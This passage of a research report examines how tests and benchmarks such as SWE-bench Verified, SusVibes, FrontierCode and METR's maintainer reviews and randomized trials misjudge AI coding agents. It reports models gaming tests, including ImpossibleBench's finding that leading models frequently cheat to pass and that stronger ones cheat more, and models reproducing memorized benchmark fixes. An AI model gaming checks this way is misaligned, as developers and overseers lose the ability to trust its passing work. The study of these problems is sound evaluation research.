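When the researchers inspected the SWE-ABS tests, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the human patch. They revised or removed those requirements before counting the rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. But these errors show that a stricter test can easily become unfair, especially when a tool writes it by looking at only one solution.

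Developers make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve:

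- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A correct patch that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
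- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, which are more likely to be flawed. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, would be flawed even if every task outside the audit were sound. In 2025 Brand and Denain had inspected 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks were invalid.

These flaws also make high scores hard to interpret. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Agents could score higher by using memorized answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had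 memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real gains in programming ability, and it stopped reporting the scores. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's study, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that seemed less affected by memorized answers, but its tests may be no stronger. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the SWE-ABS tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

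A benchmark can thus overstate an agent's ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and the errors need not cancel out. In ordinary work, when a test rejects correct code, somebody notices the failure and spends time tracing it to the test, but nobody has a reason to look when a test accepts wrong code. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone who strengthens a set of tests report both how many wrong patches the tests catch and how many valid ones they still accept.

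### Code that works and is insecure

The audits so far checked whether a patch did its task without breaking anything else. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working code is also secure. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI system and using the result with little review.

Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human developer wrote with a security hole, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that covered only what the feature should do. They then ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another, taken from the fix, to check whether the new code had the same hole. They checked the security tests by hand and revised those that depended on one particular solution.

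The most successful of the 12 agent-model combinations produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but working code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

One of these solutions was a Django function that checks a password at login. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version does extra work for them so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped this work and returned immediately. Its answers were always right, so tests of them would pass. But an attacker who measured the response times could find out which usernames existed, then target those users with fraudulent messages or stolen passwords.

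Asking the agent to be careful didn't help much. When the researchers named the kind of weakness to avoid, the share of working and secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent first work out which weaknesses to look for, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

The study shows that functional tests are a poor guide to security where a security mistake is easy to make. The researchers chose tasks on which a human developer had already made such a mistake, and the original human code had passed the same functional tests. Because of this selection, the human versions would score zero on security, so the figures don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Nor is four in five the rate for ordinary features.

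Newer agents are much better at writing code that works, and somewhat better at writing code that is secure. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, run by Endor Labs, which sells security tools, measures both. In April 2026 its highest security score was 24.0%, by the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, which produced working code for 84.9% of the tasks. On those figures, about 72% of Cursor's working solutions were insecure. Endor Labs has since reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 leads on both measures. The company also changed its grading to catch agents that recall a project's published fix from memory.

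### When the tests become the target

The agents in these audits didn't see the tests that were used to grade them. In everyday use, a coding agent often can see the tests, and it typically revises its patch until they pass. The tests are then no longer an independent check, because they helped select the patch.

Letting an agent retry until its code passes can greatly increase the chance that the programmer receives a wrong patch, even if the tests stay the same. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. With one attempt, the agent visibly fails 95% of the time, and the programmer receives a wrong patch only 4% of the time. If the agent instead makes up to 100 independent attempts and stops at the first that passes, it will almost certainly find one, and the chance that this patch is wrong is 80%.

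Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent can learn what was wrong from a failed test. But older research on automated repair found the same problem. In work that Wu and colleagues review, Long and Rinard studied two programs that searched through large numbers of possible patches. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs accepted an early patch that passed, they found fewer correct patches if they searched among more kinds.

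Wu and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote patches for 449 tasks, and another tool wrote tests for the patches. The researchers ran the patches that passed those tests on the benchmark's own tests, which they had kept hidden. They then let the models revise their patches using the visible tests, and checked again.

| | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
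|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

With revision, each model produced 22 more patches that passed the visible tests, but only 8 or 9 more that also passed the hidden ones. The models solved slightly more tasks, but passing the visible tests became a slightly less reliable sign that a patch was correct. The change is small and comes from one set-up with models that are now old, and Wu and colleagues warn against concluding that every kind of revision does harm.

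Training on tests can have a larger effect, because it changes the model and not just one patch. Every patch that passes the tests earns the same reward. If a wrong way of passing is easier to find than the right one, the model will produce it more often, and the reward will make it more likely to do so again. This behaviour can then carry over to tasks whose tests were not used in training. Tests that are too strict also distort training, because they give no reward to correct patches and may reward a model for remembering the names that the original developer used. This complicates Wei's argument that good tests make software easy to train on. One of Wei's conditions was that test results closely track real quality, and training pushes a model towards the cases where they don't.

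*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured how readily models exploit tests. It altered coding tasks so that models could pass only by cheating. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more often than weaker ones. The rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, which an honest solution can pass, but the trend is a reason not to assume that a pass will be more reliable when the agent is more capable.

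AI can write more tests to catch these errors, but its tests have the same kinds of gaps. The benchmark *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs AI-written tests on many different patches for the same issue. According to Wu and colleagues, the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the human fix for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in the sample for only 9% of the tasks. This standard is demanding because a single misjudged patch counts as failure. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" also come from the original benchmarks' tests, so errors in those tests can make the labels wrong.

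### From benchmarks to ordinary projects

PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all need a finished fix to compare with. A project with a new bug doesn't have one, so somebody has to supply the right answers. When a fix does exist, the machine work is cheap. UTBoost spent an average of $1.60 per task on generating tests, plus 300 hours of computing for the whole study, and SWE-ABS spent about $5 for each task it strengthened.

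Wrong passes may be more common in ordinary projects than in SWE-bench. Every SWE-bench task comes with a test that a developer wrote for that very fault, whereas a new request usually has no test until the agent writes one. Brand and Denain add that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from a single project, Django. Most of the benchmark's fixes are also small, and larger changes have more behavior to test. Even a small change can affect other code. In a Django example from *Probe to Generate* (2026), a patch can correct a function that makes text safe for web pages, and pass every test, but leave unrepaired a second function that handles links in that text.

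Other differences should make ordinary projects safer. Many run their whole test suite on every change, which would have caught the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues rejected by doing the same. The patches in the largest audit are from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Most importantly, a person often reads the patch before merging it, and none of these audits measured what such a review would have caught.

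Reading the code would surely catch some of the faults. A reviewer might well question a patch that removes an error message by turning off the check behind it. But Wang and colleagues had to look up two other functions in the library to fully understand what was wrong with even that short SymPy patch. They still could not decide about 51 of the 77 patches they inspected, although they had the human fix and a test that showed exactly where the two patches differed. A project's maintainers could settle many such cases, because they have the authority to decide what the software should do.

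## Blind review by project maintainers of code that passed its tests

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published the results in March 2026. The Decoder reported that maintainers would never merge about half of these patches. That figure is uncertain because the same maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches their projects had already merged.

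### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The researchers recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

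Each patch appeared on GitHub as an ordinary pull request, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainer accepted it or asked for changes, gave a reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a patch they would merge. METR paid the maintainers by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

Unlike in normal reviews, the maintainers had no test results or formatting reports, because the projects' automated checks could not run on the old copies. They knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would not normally do, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

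The maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches to check whether the benchmark was rejecting good work. These patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. The researchers therefore assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This assumption may be slightly unfair to the agents, because OpenAI's engineers found many overly strict tests among the hardest tasks.

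The researchers did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. This matters because reviewers treat the two differently when they know. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the revision and only 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source of some patches from their style, or recognized a human fix that their project had merged years before.

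### Merged human patches that fail a second review

To see how consistent the maintainers were, the researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches. All of them had passed review and become part of the project, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches were close to being mergeable. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way there, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. The disagreement was mainly about final details, where one experienced reviewer might ask for another change and a second might not. Standards may also have changed since the first review. The study can't separate these causes because no two maintainers reviewed the same patch. The researchers randomly divided scikit-learn's patches between its two maintainers.

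METR allows for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones. On average over the five models, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than the test score, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%.

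The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. The AI rate is 58% of the human rate, so about 42% of the passing AI patches fell short of the human standard. METR puts this share at "roughly half", which is a little higher.

There are reasons to think that the true share is higher than 42%, and reasons to think it is lower. The division is exactly right only if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. Suppose they also accept 10% of bad patches. If g is the share of passing patches that are good, then

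0.68 × g + 0.10 × (1 − g) = 0.39,

which gives g = 0.5, and the headline is right after all. Nobody measured how often the maintainers accepted bad patches. The baseline is also uncertain, since it comes from only 47 patches. Allowing for chance, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the share of AI patches that fall short would then lie anywhere from about 27% to 51%. METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out.

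The researchers also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models again scored roughly half as high as they had on the tests, so the gap is unlikely to come only from fussiness about the last details.

### Reasons for rejection, by model

When the maintainers asked for changes, they chose a main reason: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults in the program's behavior that the benchmark's tests had missed.

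Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed more often than its predecessor, but its acceptance rate rose little because the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for poor quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. LeadDev reported unadjusted rejection rates of between half and two thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model.

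METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
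| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and the shortest horizons are extrapolated. The only conclusion METR considers robust here is that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. When the researchers kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12 points. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, considers only the merge rates and questions whether they are rising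 at all. Five models are too few to settle either question.

### What "would not be merged" means

Maintainers who ask for changes usually expect to see a revised patch. The 47 human patches could be revised in response to such comments before they were first merged, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The first attempt is still the right thing to measure for the cost of checking, because by the time a maintainer has written comments, a person has already spent the time that automated tests were supposed to save.

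The missing automated checks may have made the agents look worse, since an agent that could see a formatting report might have fixed its formatting before anyone read the patch. Overlooking missing tests made the agents look better. The age of the issues could have shifted the models' adjusted scores either way. Maintainers who recognized an old fix would have been more likely to accept it, which would have raised the human baseline and lowered those scores. Conventions adopted since the fix would have had the opposite effect.

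The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and the three projects are well established and have strict reviewers. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that, in 2025, maintainers of such projects would have sent back a large share of the AI patches that passed the tests, probably a quarter to a half more than of comparable human work.

### Checking against doing the work directly

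For each patch, the maintainers recorded how long the review took and estimated how long it would have taken them to write a proper patch themselves. These are the checking time c and the time by hand h in the simple model of when AI saves time, and comparing them would show directly whether reviewing takes less time than writing. METR's account of the study includes neither figure.

The acceptance rate still limits how long an engineer can spend on each patch and save time overall. Many of the benchmark's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes. If 39% of the passing patches are acceptable and the engineer throws away the rest, using the agent on such a task saves time only if instructing it and reading its patch together take less than about 6 minutes. That is a short time even for a five-line change if the engineer first has to find out how the surrounding code works.

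Engineers usually repair a faulty patch instead of throwing it away, and an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), measured how much repair such patches need. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, which METR had also used in its trial of how long programmers take with AI. The human patches for these tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and took the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

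The agent's patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it was. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other quality problems and one didn't do the task correctly. Most of these faults were about as common among the 11 patches that had failed the tests. The reviewers could therefore learn from a pass whether the central function worked, but almost nothing about the rest of the patch.

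METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Doing the whole task by hand took about 78 minutes. On these figures, the agent could save time even if none of its patches were ready to merge, as long as instructing it, waiting and reading the result took less than about 36 minutes for an average patch, or 52 for one that passed. The estimates also imply that a patch that failed the tests needed about 48 minutes of repair, only 22 more than one that passed, so more than half of that time went on problems that would have remained even if it had passed.

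These numbers are very rough. The people who made the estimates had not written the original patches, only four patches had passed, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written all of them. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, because hundreds of people contribute to them. A team working on a small internal tool might have merged some of the same patches immediately.

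### Grading the way a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that holds code to the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

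FrontierCode combines several kinds of check.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model adapts on complex tasks to fit the names and structure of the agent's solution |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the fault? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the rest still work, and is the formatting right? | Runs the project's own build, test and style commands |
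| Does the patch change only what it has to? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's judgment |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model compares it with criteria that the maintainer wrote |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or as a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

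One task shows why tests alone would not be enough. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker.

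Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps this method but is stricter. It has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, an agent given a report of a bug in one part of the code may also have to find and fix the same bug in a neighboring part. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%.

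Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 49.1% in November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, although Anthropic compiled the comparison and the models ran at different effort settings. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below. At a more modest setting, it cost $6.72 per task and scored about the same as Opus 5.5 at full effort.

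Fable 5.2's average score of 49.1% on FrontierCode means that at least 49.1% of its attempts produced a patch that was mergeable by this standard, because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%. METR also found that about half of patches were good enough to merge, but its figure covered only small fixes that had already passed their tests, whereas FrontierCode's score includes every attempt, on larger tasks. Today's best agents are clearly much better at writing code that a maintainer would accept than the ones METR studied, though the two scales are too different to show how much better.

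### Whether a maintainer's standard can be automated

Much of a maintainer's judgment can be automated once the maintainer has written it down. A language model can easily recognize the split warning in the `LOG_WARNING` task if somebody tells it what to look for. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts or rejects solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. To achieve this, each task's author tried to pass the task with a deliberately bad solution, then tried to write a good one that the grader would reject. The author also wrote four more solutions of different quality to check that the grader ranked them correctly.

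Writing criteria for a specific task saves time only if they are used to check many patches. Suppose that writing the criteria takes 40 hours and that a maintainer could read one patch in 20 minutes. The criteria then save time only after 120 patches for the same task. A benchmark reaches that number quickly because it runs each model five times at every effort setting, and a company that trains a model on the task may need thousands of attempts. An ordinary project needs one good patch for each request, so it would never save as much time as it spent writing the criteria. It can justify only checks that it can reuse from one change to the next, such as running the agent's new tests on the old code, or having a language model apply the project's general style guide.

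This applies Wei's remedy, preparing the check in advance, to quality as well as tests, and it matters most for training. METR suggested in 2025 that if language models could judge code quality reliably enough to reward it, the gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer might close. Training on written criteria carries the same risk as training on tests, because the criteria have gaps too. Cognition keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as researchers audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info". A direct check would be to repeat METR's experiment on patches that FrontierCode had passed, with blind review by maintainers who didn't write the criteria.

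Such an experiment would also have to account for how inconsistent maintainers are. If they accept only 68% of merged human patches on a second look, a perfect grader would appear to disagree with them on about a third of those patches. In some respects, careful criteria are better than an ordinary review. Cognition often found that the merged human patches behind its tasks handled subtle cases badly, and in 80% of the tasks its reference solution now differs from the patch the project accepted. In one task, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project.

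Written criteria also record maintainers' standards at one moment, and those standards may change as agents do more of the writing and reviewing. METR considered whether documentation and tidy formatting will matter less when the next reader is an AI system with a better short-term memory than a person. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because those qualities seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

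## Randomized trials of how long programmers take with AI

Letting AI write code saves writing time but adds checking time, and a randomized trial can measure the net effect. Researchers randomly choose which programmers may use AI, or on which tasks, then compare how long the work takes or how much of it people finish. With enough people or tasks, random assignment evens out other differences, such as skill, so AI probably caused any clear gap that remains. A trial captures only the checking done before the researchers stop timing, and only by the people whose time they measure.

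### Early trials that found gains

The best-known early result is a time saving of 56%. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server, and randomly chose some of them to have access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Allowing for chance, the true saving could be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

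The task was unusually easy to check. The server didn't have to handle a real network, and the participants could see the twelve tests that would grade it. Timing stopped when their code first passed all twelve. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The measured time includes the checking people needed to do to pass the tests, and the pay gave them good reason to skip any more. Peng and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code, but they noted that AI could lower it if programmers were less attentive.

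Google's trial used a more realistic task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports on 96 of the company's engineers, who added a message-logging service to existing code that they had not seen before, spread over ten files. Half could use three AI features, including one that completes code and one that writes it from a description. The task was complete when all the tests passed, and the engineers had to update some of the test files themselves. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with a plausible range from 40% less time to 3% more. The task required reading a good deal of code, and the recorded times include that reading but not code review.

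The largest trials counted finished work instead of timing a task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company randomly chose which developers got access to Copilot first. Many developers with access never tried it, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on those who did. For example, if access raises output by 10% and 40% of people use it, the effect on users is about 25%.

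By this method, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 26% increase in completed pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's experiment showed a statistically significant gain on its own. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and including the poor data from that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

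A weekly count of pull requests reflects the time programmers spend checking their own code, because repairing Copilot's suggestions leaves them less time for the next pull request, but it accounts poorly for reviewers' time. If Copilot users sent their colleagues more code to review, those colleagues had less time for their own work. Some of them may have been in the group without Copilot, in which case their lost output would have made Copilot look better.

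At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose from roughly 60% to 66%, which is a good sign. The number of comments rose by 23% and the time to merge fell by 7%, but both estimates are so imprecise that review could have become much quicker or much slower. At Accenture, developers built their code (turned it into a runnable program) almost twice as often with Copilot, and the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting suggestions and using builds to find the errors. This check takes little effort, but it finds only the errors that stop a build.

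### METR's trial on real projects

METR's 2025 trial differed from these in almost every respect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew. On average, the programmers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code.

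Each programmer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, mostly tasks of up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow generative AI on each issue. When it was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none if it didn't seem useful. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

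This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier trials. The tasks came from the programmers' normal work, and the programmers defined them before knowing whether they could use AI, so splitting one task into several pull requests could not make the results look better. The researchers also counted the time programmers spent on corrections after review.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. This figure is adjusted for task difficulty because, by the programmers' own forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the difference is 34%.

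The trial involved only 16 programmers, who reported their own working times. The slowdown remained when Becker and colleagues tried other measures of time and other statistical methods. Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain it. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, but a single case isn't enough to tell whether practice was the reason.

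### Did checking cause the slowdown?

The evidence only partly supports a common explanation of the result, that the programmers lost the time they saved on writing because they had to check what the AI wrote. The researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by what the programmers were doing, at intervals of about ten seconds. On the 44 tasks with AI and a usable recording, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

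If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up take 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take 108 minutes, 8% longer than without AI. Removing the waiting as well would bring it to about 103 minutes.

This arithmetic is inconclusive because AI also saved time. The programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. If that saved 20 minutes in the example, then reviewing, waiting, writing prompts and everything else AI added must have taken 39 minutes, since the total rose by 19. The 11 minutes of reviewing would be a little over a quarter of those 39 minutes.

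The 9% is also a narrow measure of checking. The researchers labeled testing and debugging separately, so it mostly excludes time spent running AI-written code and tracing its faults. It also excludes much of the effort spent on output that the programmers rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's attempts, and one programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

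Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well and could do the work quickly by hand.
- The projects were large and complex, and AI tools coped badly with them.
- The AI's output was often unusable.
- Much of what a programmer needed to know about the project was not written down anywhere the AI could find it.

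The paper lists reviewing and cleaning up as evidence of the AI's unreliability, not as a separate explanation. The most plausible account, which combines several of the five explanations, is that programmers gave the tool work they could do quickly themselves, it often failed, and they kept using it because they thought it was helping. In the simple break-even model, a short time by hand and a low chance of a usable result leave little time for checking, even if each check is quick. However, the paper's evidence on individual causes is weak. It rests largely on interviews and on comparisons within a small sample, and the researchers describe it as speculative.

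The time spent on checking also includes correcting a patch after review, which took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers thought the pull requests were of similar quality.

The trial didn't count reviewers' time. Programmers with AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take without it. That difference may also be due to chance, but if it is real, reviewers had more to read, and the full slowdown from using AI was greater than 19%.

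| Trial | Result with AI | Checking in the count | Checking left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time | Whatever it took to pass twelve visible tests | Code review |
| Paradis and colleagues | 21% less time | Reading, building and testing by the author | Code review |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests | The author's checking and corrections | Most of the reviewers' time |
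| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time | The author's checking, and corrections after review | The reviewers' time |

### How fast people feel they are

The programmers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI but did not notice the slowdown. Before each task, they forecast how much time AI would save, and the average forecast was 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%.

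The programmers' forecasts separated long tasks from short ones fairly well, both with and without AI, but were wrong about the effect of AI itself. Outside experts did worse at predicting that effect. Economists and machine learning researchers who read a detailed description of the study predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively, even though they could earn money for accuracy.

A programmer who finishes a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it, and work that feels easy may seem quick. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. In the recordings, the programmers were idle for somewhat more of their time when they had AI. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it besides speed.

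Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Peng's freelancers guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Programmers' sense of their own speed is unreliable, and the two trials don't show a constant bias that researchers could subtract from survey answers.

In more recent surveys, most programmers say AI makes them faster. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% said that AI had reduced the time they spent on development tasks overall. Reviewing was the only one of the survey's six tasks for which respondents did not, on average, report a reduction. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on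 how the question was worded.

Even if everyone answers accurately, the gain in speed can differ from the gain in value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The task went ten times faster, but if the chart is worth only as much as an hour of the researcher's ordinary work, the hour produced no extra value. METR suspects that AI users shift towards such tasks because they now take less time.

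METR also has reasons to think the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

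| Group | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

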